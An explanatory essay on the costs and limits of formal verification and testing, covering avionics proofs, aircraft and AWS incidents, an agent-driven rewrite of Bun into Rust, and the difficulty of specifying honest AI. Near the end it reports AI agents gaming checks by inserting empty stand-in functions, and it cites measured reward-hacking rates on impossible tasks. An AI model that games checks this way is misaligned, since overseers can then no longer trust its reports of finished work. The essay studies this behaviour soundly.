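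The data-flow activity looks for unintended links between inputs and outputs. The status function should depend on the status register and nothing else.

Finally, Airbus searches for code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had left a line after the final `return`, the processor could never reach it and the proofs would not cover it. DO-333 requires a review, or an analysis that doesn't use formal methods, for this search, so a person at Airbus reads the code.

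### Robustness checks at Dassault

Since 2004, a group at Dassault Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, has experimented with automatically proving assertions in the company's flight-control software. Assertions are statements that must stay true even when inputs are abnormal. The software contains a few hundred of them, and most require a number to stay within some range. The group has tried the proofs on software units of roughly 50,000 lines.

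Dassault proves about 85% of the assertions by abstract interpretation, which runs a program on ranges of values instead of single values. If an input lies between −50 and 50, and the code doubles it and adds 10, the result must lie between −90 and 110. An assertion that the result stays below 200 therefore holds for every input in that range. The calculated ranges are sometimes wider than the true ones, so the method can fail to prove a true assertion. Dassault proves the remaining 15% with the kind of tool that Airbus uses for unit proof.

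Dassault could not compare the cost of these proofs with that of past testing, because it had never used testing for this work. Its engineers had judged that tests designed to break internal assertions would be costly and inconclusive, so control engineers had reasoned through the assertions by hand.

That manual work took an estimated person-month for every release of the software model. Setting up the automatic analysis also takes about a person-month, so it saves nothing on the first release. After that, the team can rerun the analysis and save roughly a person-month per release, until a large change to the algorithms requires an expert to revisit the set-up.

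### How much has anyone measured?

*Testing or Formal Verification* describes proof as cost-effective at both Airbus and Dassault. It says that unit proof at Airbus takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but it gives no figure. Two of its five writers were describing their own employers, Airbus and Dassault, and two others worked for firms in the software verification business.

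Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, using formal contracts, proofs and a new set of tools. Brahmi and colleagues admit that it had not reached this target by 2018 and that they had "no definite productivity measures", though they were confident of a 50% gain in productivity on the first two projects. They had measured automation, and found that tools generated 78% of the design, code and verification data for the driver that contains the status function. This percentage is a share of the text, and the remaining 22% may well take most of the time.

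*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019), a later Airbus presentation, covers two years of use by about 60 developers. They had written 3,315 C functions and proved 98.5% of them. Only 10% needed an engineer to supply extra statements about loops, and 2.3% needed manual help to finish a proof. The projects kept to their schedules, and Airbus had made the process compulsory for all new in-house avionics. Airbus knows its own costs, so it is unlikely to have done this if proofs cost more than tests. But keeping to schedule doesn't show that proofs shortened the work, and the presentation gives no percentage saved.

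Unit tests for the proved functions would have taken about 6,500 working days, or 30 person-years, at the two days per function quoted earlier. This is only a rough estimate of the work that proofs displaced, because the rate comes from outside Airbus. Airbus also has not said how long its engineers spent on contracts and proofs. Training alone took 720 person-days, since 60 people took a twelve-day course.

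The only overall figure for Airbus's productivity gain, 30% over traditional methods, is second-hand. It comes from Correnson's *Les logiques de programmes à l'épreuve du réel* (2021), which attributes it to Airbus's 2019 report on its experience. Correnson works at CEA, the French research body that develops the proof tool. Even if the figure is right, proofs may not account for all of the gain, because Airbus introduced new design languages and build tools at the same time. Airbus has also raised productivity without proofs. *ED-12C/DO-178C vs. Agile Manifesto* reports gains of 15 to 25% on three Airbus projects that switched to agile working, in which teams build software in short cycles.

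Rockwell Collins has published the hours it spent trying to prove that the built-in instructions of two of its processors were correct. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports that the first project took 308 hours per instruction and the second only 38. The second processor was simpler, though, and its designers had made it easy to verify. The comparison is also between an early proof project and a later one, so it shows that experience reduces the hours a proof takes, but not that proofs take fewer hours than tests.

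The best evidence comes from a trial sponsored by the US Air Force. Two teams checked the same part of a drone's flight-control software, working independently from the same requirements. One team wrote tests, and the other used model checking, an automatic search through every state the design can reach. The model-checking team found 12 errors, while the testing team took almost 50% longer and found none.

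However, Miller explains that the testing was not comprehensive. None of the errors given a severity rating could have affected flight safety, and three of the twelve came from features the developers had not yet built. The trial also used logic made up of on-off and multiple-choice values, which suits model checking. A later phase covered a component with a lot of decimal arithmetic, so the team had to use approximations. They still found five errors but could no longer guarantee that they had found them all.

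All these figures measure effort, not calendar time. Saving a person-month brings an aircraft forward by a month only if that person's work was delaying it. Entry into service also depends on engines, flight tests and much else. No paper in this literature shows that an aircraft entered service earlier because its software came with proofs.

Other companies were slow to follow. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, reports that five years after DO-333 came into force, no certification project had acknowledged using it. Moy manages a competing proof tool, so he had good reason to publicize a success. He blames the lack of agreement on how to apply the supplement, while *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* cites the perceived cost. There were also technical failures. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C to formulate and verify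 Low-Level* (2015) describes a trial that applied contracts and proofs to a real avionics project but could not complete all of them. Miller adds that once a firm has trained hundreds of engineers and the authorities have accepted its process, it changes tools only for a very good reason.

Firms can also produce the required evidence with less work without using proofs. In *Alternative DO-178C Verification Workflow for Enhanced Productivity*, Dormoy and Dion (2025) promote automatically generating low-level tests with the design tool SCADE and say that this speeds up certification. A supplier that already has a test-based process may find this easier than switching to proofs.

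### The Boeing 737 MAX: a requirement that was unsafe

Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since DO-178B appeared in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. They also observed that errors in aircraft already flying tend to be in the requirements themselves. Such an error contributed to the fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018.

Boeing had given the aircraft a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people.

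MCAS worked as its requirements specified. An engineer could have written a contract requiring the function to move the tail surface to lower the nose when the sensor reading passed a threshold, and a prover would have confirmed that the code met it. The mistake was in validating the requirements, before anyone wrote code. Indonesia's accident investigators criticised the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not examined how a crew would cope with the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at once. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

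Better verification could have caught a smaller fault in the 737 MAX's display software. The software was required to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing disclosed in 2019 that the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash.

US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, a delay that no saving on unit tests could have offset. The corrected MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilot.

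### The Airbus A320: corrupted data in a flight computer

On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 dropped without a command from the pilots, injuring several people on board. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a change before they could carry passengers again.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive the same day, 28 November. It named a malfunction of the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft, as a possible contributing factor. The agency warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to replace version L104 of the computer with version L103+. On most aircraft this meant reloading the earlier software,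 which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

A proof of the source code would probably have missed this defect. Such proofs assume that a stored number stays as the program left it, and radiation can flip a bit in memory. Ordinary tests make the same assumption unless someone deliberately breaks it. (Moy and Ledinot do not include the A320 among the aircraft with unit-proved software, so the case is no evidence against unit proof itself.)

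Fault injection might have caught it. Engineers corrupt stored values while the software runs and check that the commands to the elevators stay within safe limits. The directive does not say what had changed in L104, but going back one version was an acceptable remedy, so the older software presumably coped better with the corruption. Running both versions through the same faults could have exposed the difference. The technique was familiar. Brahmi and colleagues describe an Airbus test platform that feeds chosen values to a program when it reads from hardware. A proof could also cover these faults if it replaced the assumption of perfect memory with a weaker one, for example that any single stored value may change at any time. However, engineers would have to anticipate the need for the weaker assumption, and the proof would be much harder.

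The repair was fast because airlines could return to an earlier version. Boeing had no safe version of MCAS to reload, so it had to redesign the function and get it approved again.

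## Cloud infrastructure: releasing changes more often because checks are automatic

Airlines needed a few hours per aircraft to reload the older software on their A320s, but a cloud company can often withdraw a bad release within minutes because the software runs on its own machines. When redoing a release takes so little time, light checks and quick repairs are the faster approach under the simple time model. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) nevertheless proves parts of its software correct, and its engineers say they release changes to those parts more often as a result.

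### Changes that engineers put off

Reverting to an old version restores the program but may not undo the damage the program did. It doesn't recover a file that a storage service lost, or make a file private again after a faulty access check has let a stranger read it. Engineers who maintain such critical parts therefore review every change at length or decide not to make it. The time model leaves out the improvements that are never released because engineers fear this kind of damage.

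Automatic proofs can reduce both costs. The team first writes a specification and a proof, which may take years. After each later change, a computer reruns the proof, often within minutes, and the proof fails if the new code no longer meets the specification. Amazon Science describes an early trial in 2019, in which a prover checked each code submission to a library of basic functions that other AWS software uses and flagged any specification the code now violated. One full-time verification engineer and two interns, working with the developers, covered 171 of the points where a user can pass data into the library. The initial work can therefore be modest for small, well-defined functions.

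### Storage, databases and encryption

Amazon's file storage service, S3, holds 400 trillion objects, and its index keeps the details needed to find each one. According to AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, engineers used to improve this index only three or four times a year, because each change needed extreme care and extensive testing. The index also had a bug whose cause they could not find, though it did no visible harm because the system recovered automatically. The team wrote a formal specification, found the bug and proved that no others of its type remained. The team now releases updates every one to two months.

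If improvements are finished at a steady rate, the average wait for the next release has fallen from between a month and a half and two months to between two weeks and a month.

Some proofs of this kind cover a design before anyone has written the code. Brooker and Desai describe a protocol that Amazon's Aurora database uses to commit transactions (make them permanent) across several machines. Each commit needed two network round trips, each consisting of a message and its reply. Engineers modelled the protocol formally, saw that one and a half round trips, or three network crossings instead of four, would be enough, and checked that the shorter version kept every safety property.

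Brooker and Desai give two reasons why such savings are common. Writing a protocol precisely helps engineers understand it better, and being able to check a risky idea makes cautious engineers bolder. The first benefit doesn't depend on a proof, so a team might get part of it just by writing a careful specification.

The encryption case shows more clearly what the proof itself contributes. Servers use RSA, a widely used encryption method, to sign messages so that recipients can confirm who sent them. Signing mostly involves multiplying enormous numbers. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster — and faster to deploy* explains how engineers sped up signing on Graviton2, a processor Amazon designed for its own servers.

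Graviton2 can do about ten additions in the time it takes to do one multiplication, so the engineers used Karatsuba's method, which needs fewer multiplications but more additions. To multiply 23 by 14, it uses three single-digit products instead of the four taught in school: 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12, and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. Subtracting the first two from the third leaves 11, and the answer is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. The engineers applied this method to two of the three key sizes. They also moved some multiplications to a part of the processor that handles several numbers at once.

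| Key size (bits) | Signatures per second before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 299 | 541 | 81% |
| 3,072 | 95 | 127 | 33% |
| 4,096 | 42 | 81 | 94% |

The speedup came from better arithmetic, and the proof let Amazon deploy it. According to AWS, optimisations like these used to need reviews that often took months. The engineers now prove that, for any two numbers a and b in memory, the multiplication routine stores a × b in the right place and changes nothing that it shouldn't. They prove this about the machine code, so unlike Airbus, they don't need a separate argument about a compiler. They assume that the processor behaves like their model of it. The proof doesn't cover whether the running time reveals parts of the secret key, so the engineers guard against this with coding rules and tests.

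Amazon has not published how long the new process takes, so outsiders cannot tell how many months it saves. A tool that automatically reorders instructions raised the gains to between 95 and 120% for the 2,048- and 4,096-bit keys, but the engineers found that version hard to verify, so it was not in use when Amazon Science described the work.

### The authorization engine

Amazon's most detailed case is the program that decides who may do what on its cloud. More than 200 services consult it. Customers write policies, such as this simplified one:

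```
Effect:     Allow
Who:        eve
Action:     read, write
Resource:   anything in eve's folder
Condition:  file name matches photo-*.jpg
```

The asterisk stands for any run of characters. When a request arrives, the engine compares it with all the policies that apply and follows three rules:

```
some matching policy says Deny              ->  refuse
none says Deny, and some says Allow         ->  allow
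no policy matches                           ->  refuse
```

By 2019 the engine was about ten years old. Every change went through tests, several rounds of code review, a central security team and outside specialists who tried to break in. Even so, the engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a complex change was safe. They decided to build a replacement that behaved identically and came with a proof.

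#### Recovering the specification

Nobody had a complete specification of the old engine. Its public documentation gave the general rules, but customers depended on its actual behavior. The team therefore used the code and the documentation to write a specification that a computer could run.

This allowed differential testing, in which engineers give two programs the same input and check whether the outputs differ. Purely random inputs were little use because a random request almost never matches a random policy, so the engine rejects it at once and most of the code never runs. The engineers instead wrote generators that produced requests and policies likely to match. After about three person-months, their tests exercised 83% of the instructions and had exposed 13 differences between the early specification and the old engine.

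They also proved 52 lemmas, which are statements that should follow from a correct specification. For example, they proved that a Deny in any policy overrides every Allow, and that two asterisks in a row match the same names as one. A failed proof would have revealed a mistake in the specification or unexpected behavior in the old engine.

#### Proving the new engine

The specification was simple but slow. The time its rule took to match a file name could grow exponentially with the length of the name. The team wrote a faster version, whose time grows only with the square of the length, and proved that both give the same answer for every name and pattern. They did the same for the rest of the engine, one function at a time.

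They wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, because tools for verifying Java programs could not handle the old code. The engine has 2,751 lines of implementation, 11,570 lines of specification and proofs, and 1,557 lines describing the Java library functions it uses. That is nearly five lines of supporting material for each line of implementation, compared with about twenty for the first version of the seL4 kernel.

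The production system still needed Java, so the team built a translator from Dafny to readable Java. Engineers who had run the old engine could then review the new one without learning Dafny. The team did not prove the translator correct, and tests with random programs found several bugs in it. Specification, proof and implementation together took about a third of the project's effort, the translator took another third, and testing took the rest.

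For a while the proofs slowed releases down. Most changes broke at least one proof, even when the two were unrelated, because automatic provers can be sensitive to small differences in how a problem is presented. Repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The team began running the proofs in parallel on many cloud machines, which cut a full run from 30 minutes to under 10. It also rewrote the most fragile proofs so that the prover had less to find automatically. This lengthened the proof for the text-handling part from 300 lines to 1,100. The number of fragile proof steps across the project fell from 41 to 4.

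#### Shadow testing

Throughout 2023 the team ran the new engine as a shadow of the old one. Both engines received live requests, but only the old one's answers took effect, and the engineers studied every case where their answers differed. They began with 0.1% of requests and increased the share to 100% as differences became rarer.

Shadow testing exposed seven mismatches, all because the specification was wrong or incomplete. In one case, the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times because policy changes can take seconds to spread across the cloud, which made finer timing seem pointless. The old engine kept milliseconds, so a few requests got a different answer.

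The eighth version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10^15 samples, about as many requests as AWS handles in twelve days. Amazon launched it in early 2024 and kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month. It found no differences between the two and switched the old engine off.

The proof established that the code matches the specification for every possible input, including rare ones that might not turn up in 10^15 requests. Differential testing compared the specification with the behaviour that customers relied on, but only for requests that someone had made. It also checked the translator and the prover. When the engineers optimised the code between shadow versions, they proved each optimisation correct first, and none caused a wrong answer.

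For Cedar, a newer AWS language for writing access policies, the team proves properties of a small model, then writes the production code by hand and compares the two on millions of random inputs. According to the website of Lean, the proof language the team uses, the model is about a tenth of the size of the production code, and the team releases no version unless its model, proofs and tests are up to date. This approach needs no special translator, but it gives weaker assurance because only tests connect the production code to the proved model.

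#### How much faster?

*Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports a threefold speed-up. The average time per decision fell by 65%, which makes decisions about 2.9 times as fast. The team also compared times on four busy services for a week before and a week after the switch, and the average there fell by 69%.

AWS's blog post says that the new engine is "50% faster". That could mean it takes half the time per decision, making it twice as fast, or that it makes 50% more decisions per second, making it one and a half times as fast. Neither matches the threefold figure, and the post doesn't say what was measured or when. The threefold figure is more useful because it has a stated measure and is based on data from live traffic.

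The proofs may account for only part of the gain. The team was rewriting ten-year-old code, and the new version was faster than the original even before the later optimisations. A skilled team without a prover might have achieved some of the same speedup, but might not have been allowed to release the result.

### Amazon's cases as evidence

All these accounts come from Amazon. Byron Cook, who wrote the blog post, founded the company's automated reasoning group, and the people who built the authorization engine wrote the paper about it. Companies rarely write up the projects they abandon. Amazon also didn't leave a similar component unproved for comparison, so its engineers can't show that the S3 index would have stayed on quarterly updates if they had only improved its ordinary tests.

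Only the S3 figures directly compare release frequency before and after. For the authorization engine, the team says it has since made changes "swiftly" but gives no numbers. The investment was clearly large, judging by the paper's 38 authors, but the paper does not report the total effort in person-years.

If the proof saved a month of review per change (an invented figure), the four-year project would break even after 48 changes. Customers did not have to wait four years for a product, because the old engine kept working. But the project took up engineers' time that Amazon could have used to build other things.

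Amazon also gains more from proofs than a smaller firm would, because it handles more traffic. Saving one microsecond of processing on each of a billion decisions per second frees about a thousand processor cores. A firm with a thousandth of the traffic would have to do the same work on proofs to free about one core.

Smaller firms can use cheaper methods that make fewer guarantees. One is deterministic simulation, which runs a system of many machines inside a single program that controls every delay and the order of every message. Engineers can then replay a rare failure during ordinary development. Brooker and Desai say that this speeds up their work, but that many experienced engineers who join AWS have never come across it. Formal tools are even harder to learn. Many AWS engineers struggled with an early one that looked like mathematics, so the company turned to P, in which a design looks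 more like a program.

### Do speed and stability rise together?

DORA, the Google research programme, has broader data on frequent releases, though not on proofs. It measures throughput by how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned fixes.

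DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in June and July 2025. It sorted respondents into seven groups based on throughput, instability and other measures such as burnout and product quality. Two groups, which together made up 40% of respondents, had both high throughput and low instability. DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth".

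The survey shows that a team can release software quickly and keep it stable. However, 15% of respondents were on teams that released stable software slowly, 11% were on teams that regularly updated unstable systems, and 17% were on teams that were both slow and unstable. Respondents also described their own teams at a single moment, so the survey cannot establish whether releasing more often made software more stable. A skilled team with a well-designed system would probably do well on both measures either way.

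However, DORA itself has found that teams using AI deliver more but less stably. This finding comes from comparing heavier and lighter users of AI with similar traits, environments and processes. A year earlier, DORA had found that heavier AI use went with more instability and slightly lower throughput. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the more recent gain in speed was "not a huge improvement". Still, these teams appear to face the trade-off between speed and stability that DORA calls a myth, at least when they write code faster without improving their checks to match.

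DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) defines a high performer as a team with high throughput and low instability, and a low performer as the reverse. This definition isn't evidence that high throughput and low instability go together, though it may be a sensible goal for managers.

About a quarter of the survey's respondents said that a finished change reaches users within a day. Amazon's S3 index, updated every month or two, is still slow by that standard. Formal methods sped up releases of a component that had been updated unusually slowly because mistakes in it could do so much damage, and they may speed up releases of an ordinary website much less.

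### The AWS outage of October 2025

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The disruption lasted more than 15 hours and affected services including Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, according to *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services.

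AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, regularly draws up a new list of the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest list into DNS. AWS runs three so that the others can continue if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

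1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, overwrote DynamoDB's entry with its old plan.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come back into use.

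DynamoDB's entry now contained no addresses. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the entry by hand. They finished at 2:25 a.m.

Engineers call this defect a race condition, because it appears only when events happen in a particular order. Model checking is good at finding race conditions. An engineer could describe a Planner, two Enactors and the clean-up as a small model, and require that DynamoDB always has at least one address. The checker would try the possible orders of events, including this one. One fix would be to make the check and the overwrite a single step that no other Enactor can interrupt.

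AWS has not said whether anyone had verified this software. Brooker and Desai name DynamoDB among the services whose teams use P to check their designs, but a team can check how a database stores data without modelling its address entries. The failure shows that no sound proof of that requirement covered all four steps. Either nobody had verified the automation against such a requirement, or the model left out something that mattered, such as the delay between the check and the overwrite.

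The defect was also old, and nobody had noticed it until the right timing triggered it. Checking each new change would not have exposed it unless someone had also checked the existing code.

### Failures that outlast their cause

EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not fully recover from the outage until 1:50 in the afternoon, more than eleven hours after DynamoDB's entry was repaired.

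EC2 uses a management program that must check in with every physical server every few minutes to keep a lease on it. Without a lease, a server can't take new virtual machines. The check-ins depended on DynamoDB, so leases ran out while it was down during the night. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that each attempt timed out before it could finish, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovery. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted machines to empty their queues, which restored the leases by 5:28. The backlog then overloaded the system that gives new virtual machines their network settings, and that took until 10:36 to clear.

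This fits what researchers call a metastable failure, though AWS doesn't use the term. An event pushes a system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the event ends, until somebody intervenes. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. If a client gets no answer within a second, it gives up and sends the request once more. The service pauses briefly, and 300 requests pile up. Without retries, it would clear the queue in 15 seconds. But each new request waits about three seconds, so every client gives up and tries again, and the service receives 160 requests per second. The queue grows by 60 every second, and the service spends its time answering requests that clients have already given up on. Reducing demand from 80 to 70 isn't enough, since 70 clients still send 140 requests.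 The queue starts to shrink only when demand drops below 50, even though the service could handle 80 before the pause.

An ordinary correctness proof could hold throughout. Such proofs usually establish safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. In the example, every answer the service gives is correct, so a safety proof still holds. A liveness proof might show that each request eventually gets an answer, but without a time limit, so the answer can arrive long after the client has stopped waiting. Brooker and Desai count metastable failures among the most important reasons cloud services become unavailable, and say these failures don't fit neatly into either category.

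Amazon increasingly studies these failures by simulation. Engineers give a model realistic delays and loads, run it many times and see whether it recovers after a disturbance. They can sometimes reuse models they wrote to check correctness, but the tools are at an early stage, and modelling stability still takes a lot of work. Brooker and Desai add that programmers still widely recommend retrying a fixed number of times after a timeout, the behaviour that keeps the example service from recovering.

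After the outage, AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could repair the race condition. It also began building tests of how EC2's management program recovers, and planned to limit incoming work according to the length of the queue. A cloud company can recover from a bad release within minutes only if undoing the change restores the system. In October, AWS fixed the original fault in less than three hours, but recovery took most of a day.

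## Which AI behaviour can be checked and which cannot

AWS could write down exactly what its authorization engine must do and have a computer compare every answer with that specification. Developers of AI models can do much the same for some model outputs, such as code and mathematical proofs. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results, do this work far faster when they get immediate feedback from a program that checks their results. Checking the model itself is much harder because nobody has precisely defined what an honest or safe model does, and people use models in ways that no tester has thought of.

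### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a rewrite by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other fixes or features. In May 2026, agents running on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did the rewrite in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices.

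The agents could work this fast because Bun already had a test suite that could check their work. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they check Bun's behaviour from the outside and work equally well whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.39 million individual checks.

The work went roughly like this:

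1. Sumner spent about three hours with the model, agreeing how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust. The model wrote the results up as a guide, and agents tried it out on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 Zig files. One agent wrote each new file, and two others looked for bugs in it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
3. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents fixed in parallel.
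4. Agents ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.
5. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped and merged the new code into the main version.

At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, faster than anyone could read, and at first none of it worked. Sumner read samples, watched the reviewing agents and changed their instructions when he saw a mistake recur. Compiler errors and failing tests showed what still needed fixing.

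The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the rewrite and broke afterwards, all since fixed. One came from two lines that look almost the same:

```
Zig:   assert(add_file(f) == expected)          runs in every build
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(f) == expected)   removed from release builds
```

In Rust, the whole line disappears from the version that users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file in that version, although the debug version that developers use still worked. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had 2,048, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

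One of the tests also failed because the new code was better. It gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and passed only if Bun returned an error message. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. When an old program's behaviour is the standard for correctness, any difference counts as a mistake, even an improvement.

The port reached a merged version in 11 days, but Sumner writes that he was not yet confident enough to release it. The first version of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to use the port came out on 17 June, almost five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been publicly released, which supports Sumner's account. Sumner's team also put the port through 11 rounds of security review and began feeding random inputs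 to its parsers around the clock, which led to about 15 further fixes.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model, and he is only guessing that the agents replaced a year of work. Even if his guess is several times too high, the saving is large. But the tests had accumulated over five years of ordinary development. A team without such a suite would have to write one first, and to do that it would need to know what its program was supposed to do.

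### Rebuilding games and checking proofs

Reconstructing a video game's source code gives agents an even stricter check on their work. Studios sell games as machine code and keep the source private, so hobbyists try to rebuild it one function at a time. They write a candidate, compile it and compare the result with the original machine code. If every byte matches, the function is done, and if not, the differences show where to look.

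404 Media reported in October 2026, in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, that hobbyists with AI were doing work that used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that decompilation suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original. But this check doesn't show whether people can understand the code. A function compiles to the same bytes whether its variables are called `a1` and `a2` or `health` and `damage`, so a person still has to judge whether the source code is readable.

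Mathematicians can use proof checkers such as Lean to confirm that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Before such tools, checking a proof could take more time than a mathematician could comfortably spare. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers found a gap that took him about a year to repair. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of the theorem in 30 hours.

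People still have to check what has been proved. OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus. The written version is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI had not released it by 12 November. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a physicist has to judge whether that statement means what physicists mean by it. This judgement is called validation, and the physicist can make it by reading the definitions and the final statement without following every step between them.

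The same tools can check proofs about software. The AWS and seL4 projects needed several lines of specification and proof for every line of code. If agents can write most of those lines, formal verification could become practical for programs where it was never worth the effort before. Deciding what the program should do would still take as much work. A faster prover would still have missed the Core i7 bugs that came from a faulty specification.

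### Passing the check without doing the work

An agent that works quickly towards a passing result can also find ways to pass without doing the job. When Sumner asked the agents to get all of Bun's code to compile, some substituted empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile. The compiler accepted these because an empty function is legal code. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within hours the stand-ins stopped appearing.

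AI researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. One way to measure it is to give a model programming problems that have no legitimate solution and count how often it tries to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model cheated in 37.5% of cases, or 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, cheated in 45% of cases, or 37.5% when the instructions discouraged it.

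On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate was 13.3%, falling to 3.8% with the instructions. Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. These tasks were made impossible on purpose, so the rates on ordinary work should be lower. Still, instructions alone don't solve the problem, and a team that relies on an oracle has to spend time looking for ways it could be bypassed.

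Several oracles with different weaknesses are harder to get past than one. An empty function compiles but fails a test that calls it. Deleting the test would get the function past the test suite, but Sumner checked for deleted tests. Most software teams can add more such checks with modest effort because they can say what the program should do.

### No specification for "honest"

If a developer specifies honesty as "the model never states anything false", the model breaks the specification whenever it writes a short story or makes an innocent mistake. Changing the specification to "the model never states anything it believes to be false" allows for innocent mistakes, but a tester then needs to know what the model believes. The revised specification also permits misleading answers in which every sentence is true, just as a salesman can mislead a buyer by saying that a car had a careful owner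 without mentioning that three other owners were careless.

"Safe in all uses" is even harder to check, because the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. A nurse and a suicidal teenager might type the same question about the maximum dose of a painkiller, so a rule based only on the question and the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

Developers can specify narrower things, and some of them have good oracles.

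| Claim | How to check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The new program behaves like the old one | Run the same tests on both | Behaviour that no test covers |
| The proof is valid | Proof checker | The formal statement is not the intended one |
| The agent never changes files outside its folder | Block or log every attempt | Harm done inside the folder |
| The model refuses to help with fraud | People or another model grade sampled answers | Requests nobody sampled, and grading errors |
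| The model is honest | Tests of particular kinds of lie | Every other kind |

A rule about which folders an agent may access can be enforced because it concerns the software around the model. AWS's authorization engine already checks such permissions for people and programs, and it could do so for agents without anyone understanding how the model works. Such a rule limits the damage a model can do, which is often more useful than another round of tests, but it can't ensure that an agent reports its own work truthfully.

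Even with a good specification, a language model would have too many possible inputs to test one by one. It reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens. Intel's engineers could check a circuit for every input because they had a mathematical rule for the correct result, but nobody has such a rule for a good reply. Developers instead evaluate a model by trying some inputs and looking at the outputs, which leaves its behaviour on other inputs unchecked.

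### What ten thousand clean answers prove

Statistics can say how much a sample shows. Suppose each use of a model has the same chance p of a serious failure, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual approach is to rule out any value of p for which a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time:

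```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

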